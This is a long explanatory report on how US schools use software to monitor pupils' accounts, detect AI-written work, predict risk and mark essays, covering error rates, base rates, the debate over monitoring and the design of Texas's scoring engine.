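# Automated monitoring and grading of schoolchildren and the errors it produces

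## Machine judgements of pupils and the kinds of error they make

Schools use software to scan what pupils write and search for on school accounts, mark their essays, estimate whether a chatbot wrote their homework, and predict from school records who will fail or drop out. Teachers and officials act on the results, some of which are wrong. Most of the evidence about these systems comes from the United States.

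At Lawrence High School in Kansas, a program called Gaggle flagged Natasha Torkzaban for editing a friend's college admission essay. The school district had hired Gaggle to search pupils' accounts for signs of self-harm or violence. Torkzaban was logged into her school account, but the essay was in her friend's personal account, according to the Washington Post report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Torkzaban said she was flagged because the essay contained the words "mental health" (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*).

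In July 2025 a teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some marks on the state test did not match the pupils' essays. Software had given one essay zero out of seven. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, re-marked it and gave it six, as Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025).

Four kinds of system produce judgements like these, and a different decision follows from each:

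- Account monitoring software scans pupils' messages, documents and searches and sends the school an alert, a notice that names the pupil; staff then decide whether to question the child, call the parents or involve the police.
- A scoring engine gives a mark to written work, and the mark can decide whether a pupil passes a test or has to take a remedial class.
- An AI-writing detector estimates whether a text came from a chatbot, and a teacher decides whether to accuse the pupil of cheating.
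- Continuous assessment and early-warning systems infer ability or risk from a pupil's record, and staff use the result to choose the pupil's next work or to pick who gets extra help.

### How widely schools use them

The broadest recent figures come from *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit that campaigns for digital civil rights. Between June and August 2025, the group surveyed 806 teachers and 1,018 parents of children in grades 6 to 12 (roughly ages 11 to 18), along with 1,030 pupils in grades 9 to 12. About 89 per cent of the teachers and 87 per cent of the pupils said that their school monitored pupils' online activity, but only half of the parents said so. The teachers' figure has been 88 or 89 per cent for four school years running.

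That question covered any tracking of what pupils do online, including when they log in, so a teacher who can see the class's screens during a lesson would answer yes. CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), a survey by an association of school technology leaders, asked a narrower question and got a much lower figure, with 38 per cent of districts using AI tools to monitor pupils' safety. It drew 607 responses between January and March 2026, and each district presumably counted once, whatever its size. Neither survey comes from a neutral party, since the nonprofit behind the first argues for limits on monitoring and CoSN's partners for the second included Lightspeed Systems, which sells it. The share of American pupils whose writing passes through AI safety software probably lies between the two figures, but nobody seems to have measured it. O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based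 Online Surveillance of Youth*, found no up-to-date public data on how common the practice is. They instead counted 14 companies selling such monitoring, 10 of which reported using AI to flag pupils' activity.

Automated scoring is used both in classrooms and on state tests. In the survey by Laird and colleagues, 45 per cent of teachers had used AI grading tools during the 2024–25 school year, which might mean anything from suggesting a comment to giving a final mark. An undated page by Pearson, a company that sells automated scoring, lists 13 states that use it on their tests. Massachusetts, Texas and Ohio also use it but are not on the list. Neither is New Hampshire, which used it before temporarily returning to human markers in 2024 (Gibson 2024, *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays*). Together, these sources give a total of at least 17 states that have marked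 essays this way.

Software alone marked about 90 per cent of the essays on New Jersey's state tests in 2025, according to Government Technology. Texas hired about 6,000 temporary human scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, when it introduced its scoring engine. The Texas Tribune (2024) linked the engine's introduction to a redesigned test with six to seven times as many written answers.

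AI-writing detectors barely existed before ChatGPT, but in the same 2025 survey, 43 per cent of teachers said they used one regularly. Detectors appeal to teachers because, as Fortune (2026) described, they can no longer assume that a pupil who hands in a tidy paragraph on the theme of a short story has read it.

Prediction is more common than its low profile would suggest. In all, 61 per cent of teachers said that their school used pupils' data to predict outcomes such as dropping out or college readiness, and 20 per cent said that their school or district tried to predict which pupils would commit a crime or an act of violence. These answers cover any use of data, so some of the 61 per cent may have been thinking of little more than a spreadsheet of absences. Separately, 41 per cent of teachers reported using AI for adaptive testing, in which a pupil's earlier answers determine the next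 question.

### Counting the errors in a yes-or-no judgement

Monitoring software, detectors and early-warning systems all sort people into flagged and not flagged. Typically the software calculates a score, such as an estimated probability that a message signals self-harm, and flags everything above a chosen threshold.

In an invented school of 1,000 pupils, 50 are in real danger of hurting themselves. This 5 per cent is the base rate, the share of real cases among everyone checked. The software can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a pupil it flags when nothing is wrong, and a false negative is a pupil in danger whom it misses. The table gives the software's results for these pupils at two thresholds.

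| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils in danger, flagged | 45 | 30 |
| Pupils in danger, missed (false negatives) | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless pupils, flagged (false positives) | 95 | 19 |
| Harmless pupils, not flagged | 855 | 931 |
| Sensitivity: share of real cases that get flagged | 45 of 50 = 90% | 30 of 50 = 60% |
| False positive rate: share of harmless cases that get flagged | 95 of 950 = 10% | 19 of 950 = 2% |
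| Precision: share of flagged cases that are real | 45 of 140 = 32% | 30 of 49 = 61% |

Raising the threshold spares 76 harmless pupils an awkward interview or worse, but the software also stops flagging 15 pupils who needed help. Better software can reduce both errors because its scores separate the two groups more cleanly. With any given piece of software, though, a school can reduce one error only by increasing the other.

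Choosing a threshold means weighing the harm done by each kind of error, which differs from one system to the next. A missed suicide plan may end in a death, which is a reason to set a low threshold and accept more false positives. AI-writing detectors call for a higher threshold, because a missed case means that one pupil got away with a chatbot's essay, while a false accusation can mark a pupil's disciplinary record and alienate the child from school, as an interviewee told Education Week (2024). After Gaggle mistook a photography class's pictures for nudity, Lawrence officials said that they had adjusted its settings to cut false alerts. They could not have learned from the alerts alone whether the new settings missed more real cases.

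The base rate matters as much as the threshold, and people tend to overlook it. Move the low-threshold software, unchanged, to a school where only 10 pupils in 1,000 are in danger. It flags 9 of the 10, and it also flags 10 per cent of the other 990, which is 99 pupils. Precision drops from 32 per cent to about 8 per cent, although sensitivity and the false positive rate have not moved at all. The general formula is

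precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

When the base rate is very low, most alerts will be false unless the false positive rate is even lower. Planned school shootings are that rare. AI-written homework is presumably much more common, so a detector with the same false positive rate would be right in a far larger share of its alerts, at least in a class where many pupils use chatbots.

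Two common ways of reporting results hide these errors. One is to quote "accuracy", the share of all judgements that are right. In the invented school, the low-threshold software judges 900 of the 1,000 pupils correctly, but a program that never flagged anybody would judge 950 correctly. The other is to quote a "false alarm rate" without saying what it is a share of. A company that reports a 1 per cent false positive rate means that its software flags 1 per cent of harmless cases. When reporters find that almost two-thirds of the alerts in Lawrence came to nothing, they are giving a share of alerts, which puts precision at a little over a third. Both figures could be true of the same software.

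A school can calculate precision from its log of alerts if somebody records how each alert turned out. It cannot calculate sensitivity from the log, because the log omits children whom the software missed. To calculate the false positive rate, the school would also need to know how many harmless pupils or messages the software checked. Companies are better placed to know these figures, but Lurye found that they do not readily share them.

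All of these measures depend on someone knowing which cases were real, which is harder than it looks from the table. In Lawrence, school officials decided which alerts were nonissues, so the error count is only as reliable as their judgement. With a detector, the pupil either wrote the essay or did not, but the teacher often has no way to find out which. With prediction, the response to a warning can change the outcome. If an early-warning system flags a pupil as likely to drop out, a counsellor steps in and the pupil graduates, the case looks like a false positive in the records, even though the warning may have led to the help that kept the pupil in school.

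### Marking errors, where there may be no true mark

Marking differs from the other cases because an essay may have no true mark to compare with the software's. The Lowell essay was marked out of seven because the state's rubric, the written rules for awarding marks, allows up to four points for developing ideas and three for the conventions of standard English in grades 3 to 5, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*. Whether a nine-year-old's ideas deserve two points or three is a matter of judgement, and two careful readers can disagree. The literature review in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) notes that essay marking that relied wholly on people was "often inconsistent across raters".

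Test agencies use human marks as a proxy for the correct mark. Texas collected 3,000 answers, put them through two rounds of human scoring, and trained its engine to predict the mark a person would have given. Ohio similarly builds its engine from human-scored answers, according to the Ohio Department of Education's *Machine Scoring FAQs*. Lorié and Dadey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, a paper for state education officials, make validation against human ratings a condition for using any engine on live tests. An engine's "error" therefore means how much its marks differ from a human marker's, judged against how much human markers disagree with each other.

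In an invented example, two people mark the same 100 essays on a seven-point scale. They give the same mark to 60, differ by one point on 35, and differ by more on 5. An engine that matches the first marker exactly on 62 essays has disagreed with that marker on 38, yet by the usual standard it has done slightly better than the second human. Real engines now get about that close. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found that several large language models, the technology behind chatbots, came near to the agreement between human raters on national exam essays and occasionally passed it. That is a real achievement, but if the human markers share a blind spot, this standard will not count it as an error when an engine copies it.

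Marking errors also vary in size, unlike false positives and false negatives. When Crocker-Roberge re-marked three essays in Lowell, one mark was off by a point, one by two, and the third was the zero that became a six. Two readers might easily differ by one point, and arguably by two, but six is too many to be a difference of judgement. The state traced the bad marks to a technical fault. Errors of any size can cancel out in an average. An engine that marks half the essays a point too low and the other half a point too high will match the human average exactly.

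In Texas, a person marks any answer on which the automated scoring engine's confidence falls below a set threshold. The Texas Education Agency found in its report on the spring 2024 tests, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, that the engine did badly on these answers, and took this as a sign that the threshold was catching the hard ones. That reading is reasonable, but the finding doesn't show how many hard answers the engine marked with misplaced confidence.

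A pass mark can also turn an ordinary difference of opinion about an essay into a false positive or a false negative. A pupil who fails the state English test in Texas may have to take remedial English the next year, as the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* describes. A one-point disagreement between the scoring engine and a human reader may have no practical effect on a pupil far from the pass mark, but it decides whether a pupil on the line passes or fails.

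## Monitoring pupils' accounts: how it works and the arguments for and against

Suppose a 14-year-old girl is at home on a Friday evening, writing a short story for English in Google Docs, and one of her characters says she wants to die. Monitoring companies and schools have described what their systems would do with such a story.

### From the pupil's keyboard to the principal's phone

The company can see the story because the school district has given it access. Many districts do this through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets one company's software read what another company stores. Gaggle (2021) told three US senators investigating the industry, in a letter, that the district authorises it to read pupils' work in Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and Canvas, a system for setting and handing in coursework, and that some school email passes through its mail servers.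 Other companies put software on the laptops that schools lend to pupils, or add an extension to the web browser.

Software installed on a laptop monitors only that laptop, but monitoring a pupil's account covers her use of it on any device. GoGuardian (2026), one of Gaggle's larger competitors, announced in July that its new Google Docs connection would reach pupils' own smartphones. In Connecticut, Bethel Public Schools tells families in *Lightspeed Alert* that the software of the same name also scans searches on personal devices logged into the school network or a school Google account.

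The range of monitored material has grown too. Gaggle told the senators in 2021 that it did not monitor web browsing, but its *Student Trust and Privacy Center* now lists activity in Safari, Edge and Chrome. Monitoring now extends to chatbots as well, and Gaggle describes sending an alert about a message that a pupil had typed to one but not yet submitted. Securly, another monitoring company, examined pupils' conversations with AI tools and classed 2 per cent, or more than 24,000 queries, as potentially unsafe. Education Week (2026) reported that in two cases involving suicide Securly "unmasked" the pupil and told the district.

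Once the software has the text, the simplest way to decide whether to flag it is to check it against a list of keywords, but this would catch the girl's story for the same reason as a real suicide note. Companies therefore add machine-learning classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples. In 2021 Gaggle trained its classifiers on an average of 45 million items that its own reviewers had labelled as concerning or not relevant, tested them on another 25 million, and replaced them every four to eight weeks. The classifier thus learns to predict how a Gaggle reviewer would label an item, including the reviewer's likely mistakes, much as a scoring engine learns to predict a marker's mark.

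Large language models now do some of this sorting. Since December 2023 Securly has used one to judge whether documents in Google Drive or OneDrive are homework, and it sends no alert for those it judges to be. Flags in those two services fell by 30 per cent, from 9,511 in the first week of November 2023 to 6,701 in the first week of December. This system would probably raise no alert about the girl's story, but it might also miss a real plea for help written into an English essay. ManagedMethods uses a language model later in the process, to write staff a short explanation of why the software flagged something.

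The software then gives each flagged item a severity level. GoGuardian's product, Beacon, has five: Active Planning, Suicide Ideation, Self Harm, Help & Support, and Suicide Research. GoGuardian gives "I want to die" as an example of Suicide Ideation, so the story would probably get that level. Help & Support covers pupils who look up a hotline number or a support forum, for themselves or for a friend, although Beacon ignores such searches on .edu and .gov sites. Securly also checks the item against the pupil's past activity and gives the pupil a running "Wellness Level" from All Clear to Critical.

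Whether a person at the company reads the story depends on which company the school has hired. GoGuardian's reviewers see only Active Planning alerts, and only from schools that have its round-the-clock service; school staff get the rest by email. GoGuardian counted more than 122,000 Active Planning alerts in 2025 and escalated more than 7,000, though the larger figure may include schools without that service. At Gaggle, a reviewer reads everything the software flags. The first reviewer checks the surrounding text to see whether the concern is real, and passes anything that seems to be to a second, who decides how serious and urgent it is. A reviewer who reads the whole page should notice that the girl is writing fiction, but reviewers sometimes miss this. In Vancouver, Washington, where the district uses Gaggle, a school called a pupil to the principal's office over a short story with a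 mildly violent scene, according to a 2025 investigation by The Hechinger Report, the Associated Press and the Seattle Times.

Reviewers see a small fraction of the items the software scans, and schools receive an even smaller fraction. Gaggle analysed about 10 billion items in the 2020–21 school year and reported 0.0036 per cent of them to schools, or about one in 28,000. That matches its letter to the senators, which lists 340,306 emailed alerts and 20,085 emergency phone calls. Suicide and self-harm accounted for 8,715 of the calls, nudity or sexual content for 6,849, and violence towards others for 3,334.

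Gaggle emails the school's chosen contacts about anything concerning but not urgent, and telephones if somebody seems to be in immediate danger. It says it responds to the most serious incidents in about 15 minutes. If three attempts to reach the school fail and a child's life appears to be at risk, the company asks the police to check on the child. Gaggle says this happens in about 0.41 per cent of the incidents it reports, which at the 2020–21 volume would be roughly 1,500 police visits a year. GoGuardian's reviewers work down a list of staff the school has drawn up, ending with a "Last Responder" who must be reachable at any hour. GoGuardian says its reviewers do not call parents.

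Schools make many of the decisions about how monitoring works. GoGuardian's customers choose the categories of risk they want alerts for and how sensitive the alerts are in each, in effect setting a threshold. The company told the senators that only about a third of customers switched off monitoring outside class hours, and BloombergQuint reported that alerts peaked between 5 p.m. and 6 p.m.

Under a proposed procedure in one American district, BPS101's *7:190-AP8 Lightspeed Alert Response Procedure*, the response to an alert depends on its severity level. Staff need not act on a low or medium alert. The principal reviews a high alert by the end of the school day, or on the next school day if it arrives out of hours, so a high alert about the girl's story on a Friday night could wait until Monday. An imminent alert requires immediate action, and the company may telephone. Principals and student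 services staff, not the technology department, make any judgement about a pupil.

Paige, Boudreaux and Ayer (2024) of RAND, a US research institute, found in *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* that many schools automatically send suicide alerts to local police at weekends and on holidays, when no staff are on hand to read them. Gaggle treats the police as a last resort, but a school that does this would send an officer to the girl's door before any teacher had seen her story.

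### What 14 companies offer

O'Daffer and colleagues published the most systematic study of the industry in July 2025. They searched a database of public contracts and an index of educational software and found 169 candidate companies. They kept the 14 that monitored pupils' communications, social media or browsing, tied alerts to named pupils, marketed to schools and were still in business. Between February and June 2024, two coders independently recorded what each company's website offered, then resolved disagreements by discussion.

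| Reported on the company's website | Companies out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Uses AI to flag pupils' activity | 10 |
| Has a human team to review alerts | 6 |
| Monitors at any hour and in any place | 12 |
| Monitors at least some activity on personal accounts | 6 |
| Monitors at least some activity on pupils' own phones | 5 |
| Gives each pupil a "risk" or "wellness" score | 4 |
| Contacts the police after hours when needed | 2 |
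| Publishes its prices | 1 |

The other four companies also automated their flagging, but did not make clear how. Sergeant Laboratories published almost nothing about its service and declined to tell the researchers more.

O'Daffer and colleagues studied company websites because school administrators see them when buying, but they acknowledge that a website is a marketing tool. It shows what a company sells, which may be more than any particular school switches on. Their count of six companies with review teams also looks too low. The study lists Gaggle as having no review team, although Gaggle had described its reviewers to the senators in 2021 and still advertises them. It lists Securly the same way, but Securly has analysts who assess alerts for its customers. Including these two would raise the count to eight. That count would still combine companies that check every alert with those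 that check only the most serious.

Britain has a similar market. Senso's *Safeguarding, Classroom Management and IT Tools for Schools* offers phrase detection, screen captures and human moderation, and the company says it serves more than 12,000 schools in 30 countries. However, the arguments over monitoring are best documented in the United States.

### The case for monitoring

Supporters argue first that a missed warning can end in a child's death. Paige and colleagues note that suicide is the second leading cause of death among Americans aged 10 to 14. In its letter, Gaggle describes a Friday evening when it warned Chris Taylor, a high school principal, that a pupil might be about to kill herself. The district's records system was down, so Taylor drove to the school with the assistant principal and the chief of police to find the parents' number on paper. They reached the girl's mother,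 who found her daughter about to take an overdose. Taylor believes the girl would have died without the alert.

Gaggle believes that its phone calls in 2020–21 saved at least 1,400 lives, and GoGuardian claims to have prevented physical harm to 18,623 pupils since March 2020. These totals depend on the companies' own judgement of what would otherwise have happened. Individual cases have better support because school staff report them too. Staff and health care providers interviewed for RAND described pupils at imminent risk whom the school would probably not have identified in any other way, according to *New research explores the use of AI tools in identifying students*, a summary by California's school boards association (CSBA).

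The argument for monitoring to prevent violence is that it can catch warning signs. Lightspeed Systems, which makes the software used in Bethel, says that 74 per cent of school shootings followed online indicators that its software and staff could have identified. Even if that is right, the figure leaves out pupils who write similar things and never hurt anyone, who probably far outnumber the attackers.

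Supporters also point to the shortage of counsellors. Vancouver's contract with Gaggle cost $328,036 for three school years, about the price of one extra counsellor. One more counsellor could not read everything the district's roughly 22,000 pupils write, especially at night. Lightspeed Systems' *School Violence Prevention* says the company's reviewers spare districts from watching for alerts around the clock. Gaggle adds that some children do not know how to ask for help, and scanning every account gives quiet children the same chance of being noticed. A Vancouver counsellor who receives three or four alerts a month said that many families had no idea their child was struggling, but also that pupils find a way around the software once they know it is flagging them.

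Monitoring can also give a child a way to reach an adult. In the Highline district near Seattle, a middle school pupil who may have been a victim of trafficking wrote messages knowing that a member of staff would read them through Gaggle. Susan Enfield, then the superintendent, said this was the pupil's way of asking for help.

Supporters, however, think a false alarm does little harm. Chele Pierce, a counsellor at a Vancouver high school, said that an alert gave her a chance to meet a pupil she might not otherwise have met. The pupil whose short story set off an alert partly agreed. She was glad that the school was being careful, but thought it "a bit much". How much harm a false alarm does depends on the child and on the number of alerts. In the year to October 2024, Gaggle sent the Vancouver school district alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils, around a tenth of its total.

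The last argument concerns the school's ownership and liability. The school owns the laptop and the account, and Gaggle maintains that a child using them should have no expectation of privacy. Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, said that if a pupil's online exploration ends in a threat, the school will be held liable. The sample press release that Gaggle gives to new customers lists protection from liability among the benefits. But monitoring can also expose a school to liability, because an alert left unread until Monday is a record of a warning the school did not act on. Gaggle also cites the Children's Internet Protection Act, the federal law on internet safety in schools. O'Daffer and colleagues point out that the law requires web filtering, which blocks harmful sites. Reading a pupil's diary and sending it to the principal is a different and more invasive practice.

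### The case against monitoring

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, argues that schools are giving up pupils' privacy for an unproven benefit. It objects that Gaggle designed the measure behind its claim of 5,790 lives saved between 2018 and 2023 and keeps secret how its software works, so outsiders cannot test either. EFF thinks the shortage of counsellors explains why schools buy the product but does not justify it. Signing a contract is easier than hiring a counsellor, and it gives officials an answer when parents ask what the school is doing about mental health. Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND told The Hechinger Report that more alerts would not improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counsellors to respond.

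A second complaint is that the software searches everyone, all the time, without any reason to suspect them. A teacher who hears a threat has grounds to look further, but monitoring software reads every pupil's work to look for such grounds. In 2021 the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank whose student privacy pledge Gaggle has signed, argued that scanning what pupils do off campus may in some circumstances breach the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional bar on unreasonable searches (Education Week, 2021).

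Schools can customise monitoring software, and Kristin Woelfel, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, worries about who decides what it searches for. She told The Pitch, in *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*, that somebody need only decide to find every pupil who fits some category. Families often cannot refuse monitoring. When Tim Reiland, a parent in Owasso, Oklahoma, asked whether his daughter could bring her own laptop instead of using the district's, the district said no. Paige and colleagues found that elsewhere, families who opt out must supply their own computer, which many cannot afford.

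Opponents also distrust what schools and police do with alerts. Gaggle says its product is not for punishment, but the school decides how to use the alerts. A teacher told the RAND researchers about a pupil in a mental health crisis whom the school suspended instead of sending to a counsellor. The court case *Merrill v. Marana Unified School District* concerns a punishment for an email that a pupil had drafted off campus (Dunn, 2026, *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron*). EFF worries more about the police, who have little training for a child's mental health crisis and can make one worse by turning up.

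The pupil journalists of Lawrence, Kansas, argued more narrowly that Gaggle gave officials access to reporters' notes, photographs and drafts, which journalists have a right to keep from those in authority. In response, the district took the software off their devices, though it renewed its contract with Gaggle. When pupils had to answer for supposedly nude photographs, neither they nor administrators could check the accusation, because Gaggle had deleted the pictures from the pupils' school accounts and administrators could not see what it had flagged.

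The school board in Durham, North Carolina, voted in 2023 to stop using Gaggle because it decided the software was not worth the risk of outing pupils or damaging their relationships with adults. The district had begun a pilot in 2021, and most staff who answered its surveys found the software helpful. Then an LGBTQ+ advocate told the board that an alert about self-harm had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family. Glenn Thompson, a pupil in the final year of high school, said a teacher had promised that an assignment on mental health would be confidential, but Gaggle alerted officials to something private that a classmate had written for it. Thompson said that nobody in the class, including the teacher, had known about the pilot.

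Durham's decision challenges the idea that a false alarm leads only to one conversation. The alert about self-harm may well have been correct, and the harm came from what the family learned because of it. A school that measured only false positives would have missed that harm.

Storing the evidence also creates a risk that it will leak. Gaggle saves a screenshot of whatever triggers an alert, and Vancouver accidentally gave reporters links to almost 3,500 unredacted documents with no password protection. In them, at least six pupils had written about being gay or transgender, or about struggling with their gender. Gaggle has since made the links require a login after 72 hours. It leaves them open until then so that staff who get an alert on their phones at night can respond quickly.

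### RAND's conditions

RAND's researchers take a position between supporters and critics of monitoring. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024, first released in December 2023) draws on interviews with school staff, health care providers, parents and others. K-12 Dive, a trade news site, reported RAND's view that monitoring is one potentially useful way to prevent suicide, while EFF cited the paper as showing that the software may do more harm than good.

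Paige and colleagues, who worked on the report, are parents themselves and write that the extra layer of safety can at first feel like "a no-brainer". They also think it might well create more problems than it solves, because no study has checked whether flagged pupils were at risk, or looked for pupils at risk whom the software missed.

They want families to get full information and be able to opt out without penalty, and they want governments to regulate the industry, but they do not ask schools to stop monitoring. The RAND report adds that schools should set consistent procedures for responding to alerts and track what happens to the pupils involved, and that companies should share data so that others can evaluate the software. This tracking would begin to provide the evidence that both sides lack. A penalty-free opt-out is harder to provide, because a family that cannot afford a laptop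 can freely opt out only if the school will lend one without the software.

Some of this dispute would survive any amount of evidence. People who think that a child is entitled to a private diary would object to software that read it with perfect accuracy. But the two sides also disagree about matters of fact:

- How many alerts concern a child in real danger, and how many such children does the software miss?
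- Do company reviewers and school staff catch the false alarms before a pupil suffers for them?
- Do fewer pupils die or get hurt in schools that monitor, or would adults have noticed the same children anyway?
- Do pupils who know about the software stop writing and searching for the things that would show they need help?
- How often does an alert lead to counselling, and how often to punishment, a police visit or a disclosure to the pupil's family?
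- Do these costs fall more heavily on some pupils, such as those who are LGBTQ+ or who have no computer except the school's?

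## Marking essays by machine: how it works and the arguments for and against

A scoring engine has to mark everything pupils write for a test, whereas monitoring software picks a few worrying items out of billions. Since the 1960s developers have built scoring engines by counting features of the text, training neural networks on essays that people had already marked, or giving a large language model the rubric. Newer products still use the older methods. The engine behind the Texas state tests, for example, still measures spelling and paragraphing.

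### Counting features of the text

Ellis Page of the University of Connecticut started Project Essay Grade in December 1964. Teachers judge qualities such as apt word choice, which no computer of the time could measure, so Page had the computer measure features that tend to accompany those qualities, such as the share of uncommon words. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), he called the quality a "trin" and the measured feature a "prox".

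For the first trial, at least four teachers independently judged each of 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured 30 features, among them the essay's length, its commas, its spelling errors and the average length of its words. Page then ran a multiple regression, a calculation that finds the weights with which several measurements together best predict another one, in this case the teachers' mark. With every feature on a common scale, the formula is

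predicted mark = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + … + (weight 30 × feature 30).

The two largest weights were 0.32 for essay length and 0.30 for variation in word length. If two essays differed only in length, and one was longer by a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around the average), the longer essay's predicted mark was about a third of a standard deviation higher, regardless of what the extra words meant.

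To check the method, Page worked out the weights on 138 essays, used them to mark 138 others, and compared the results with the marks of four human judges. The correlation between any two of the five sets of marks ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match. Page printed the figures without saying which set was the computer's and challenged readers to pick it out. Page acknowledged that the program largely ignored word order. Shuffling the words inside every sentence would have left most of the measurements unchanged.

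ETS, the American testing organisation behind the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), has used an engine called e-rater since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version with ten features. These include four rates of error, in grammar, usage, mechanics and style. Two other features measure how rare and how long the words are, and two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of earlier essays at each mark.

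The other two features, organisation and development, generally carried the most weight. The program labels each part of the essay as introduction, thesis, main point, support or conclusion, and compares the result with a five-paragraph essay. A missing part lowers the organisation score, and a fourth main point adds nothing. Development is the average length of the parts. Neither feature depends on whether the argument is coherent or the facts are true, and Attali and Burstein wrote that such systems "do not actually read and understand essays as humans do".

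Another weakness of older engines was that developers usually ran a new regression for each essay question. Ben-Simon and Bennett, in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, objected that both the features and their weights could then change from one question to the next, with no theory of good writing to justify the change. Attali and Burstein addressed this by using the same ten features for every question and, in one variant, the same weights. The resulting marks matched human marks about as well as before.

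### Learning from essays that people have marked

A neural network turns the text into long lists of numbers and adjusts its internal weights until its output comes close to the human marks on the training essays, so the developer no longer chooses the features. In a transformer, the design also used for chatbots, the numbers for each word depend on the words around it, so shuffling the words in a sentence does change the result. Cambium Assessment, which runs state tests in Texas, New Jersey, Ohio and New Hampshire, said in 2022 that it had used neural networks in live scoring for four years and had more recently added transformers.

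Such an engine has to be trained on each essay question it marks. Chris Rozunick, who directs test development at the Texas Education Agency, told the San Antonio Report that the state's engine cannot apply its training on one question to another. This explains why New Hampshire temporarily returned to human markers. Gibson reported that the state had new essay questions that Cambium had not yet trained its software to mark.

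It is also hard to find out why a neural network gave a particular mark. Anybody could see from Page's formula how much an essay had gained from its commas. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) quotes a report on the Duolingo English Test that warns that scoring directly with deep learning "cedes both control and verifiability". Duolingo still uses language models, but each measurement from one affects only a single component of the mark.

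### Giving a language model the rubric

A large language model is trained on a vast body of text before it marks any essays. The user gives it the question, the rubric and the pupil's work and asks for a mark. It needs no marked essays on that question, so a teacher can use it on homework set that morning. Unlike a feature counter, it can respond to the meaning of a sentence, and it may have enough general knowledge to detect a factual error. However, unless the user supplies them, it does not have the sample essays that human markers use to tell a 2 from a 3.

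A rubric usually asks for separate judgements on grammar, vocabulary and so on, and Huang and colleagues tested whether language models make them separately. They examined 25 models on 75 human-marked answers from an English test for college students in Taiwan. Another model rewrote 26 of the better answers, making each worse in one respect at a time. The researchers compared each marking model's internal activity on the original and worsened versions and found a pattern for each rubric category. They then strengthened one of these patterns while the model marked a worsened answer.

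If the model scored grammar separately, strengthening the grammar pattern should have helped an answer with spoiled grammar much more than strengthening the vocabulary pattern. The advantage was only about 2 per cent of the effect, and the researchers detected none in the ten comparisons reliable enough to test. These models seem to score something like overall quality, so a pupil given 2 for grammar and 4 for vocabulary by one of them should not give much weight to the difference. The models were small, with at most about 10 billion parameters, and had not gone through the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot, so the result may not hold for the far larger models that teachers use.

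### How Texas divides the marking between software and people

State tests mostly use a hybrid design, in which software marks everything and people re-mark a part. Texas first tries out new questions in a field test, which does not affect pupils' results. Educators choose answers that clearly illustrate each mark. Human markers train on these answers and must pass a qualifying set, and the software then learns from the marks they give.

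Markers give a Texas essay up to three points for ideas and up to two for conventions. Two people each mark the ideas, and the pupil's score for ideas is the sum of their marks, out of six. The engine imitates this with two models, one trained on the first marker's marks and the other on the second's. Each model gives a probability for every possible mark, and the engine picks the most probable total.

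Suppose the first model gives a probability of 0.6 to a mark of 2 and 0.4 to a mark of 3, and the second gives 0.3 to a 2 and 0.7 to a 3. A total of 4 has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and a total of 6 has 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. A total of 5 can be 2 + 3 or 3 + 2, so its probability is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. The pupil gets 5, although the models' probabilities imply a 46 per cent chance of a different total.

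Another statistical model uses patterns like this to produce a confidence value, an estimate of how likely the engine's mark is to match the final human one. It learns from answers that have both marks. For each question, the software sends the tenth of answers with the lowest confidence values to people. Because this cut-off is relative, people would still receive only about a tenth of the answers because of low confidence, even if the engine marked the whole question badly. To guard against that, people also mark a random sample of about 10 per cent of the answers that software does not automatically zero, without seeing the engine's result. The agency told The Austin Chronicle (*Making the Grade*, 2026) that if an engine does not match human marking well enough, the agency pauses scoring, retrains the engine and re-marks the answers.

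The Texas Education Agency published the figures for spring 2024, when pupils wrote about 3.2 million essays for the reading and writing tests.

| What happened to the essay | Share of essays |
|---|---|
| The engine's mark stood | about 61% |
| A person marked it because the engine's confidence was low | 16.5% |
| The software gave it zero automatically | about 10% |
| A person marked it as part of the random sample | 9.0% |
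| A person marked it because the software found something odd | 3.7% |

Low confidence accounts for more than a tenth because a person marked any answer flagged by either of two versions of the engine. Soon after the test, Cambium retrained the engine on human marks from the random sample and ran every answer through it again. Counting the short answers, people marked 28.2 per cent of 9.7 million answers, a little more than the 25 per cent the state had promised. The human mark always replaces the engine's.

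The engine has nine codes for unusual answers, and only three of them send the answer to a person, for example when it contains many words that are missing from the training answers. The other six give an automatic zero with no human check. They cover blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", answers mainly in Spanish, essays of eight words or fewer, repeated text, and essays in which at least 80 per cent of the text matches the passage, question or directions. Among third-graders, who are about nine, nearly 16 per cent of essays got an automatic zero. Most of these zeros are probably fair, but the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) had said publicly that trained people would mark the answers with codes, and people did not mark most of them.

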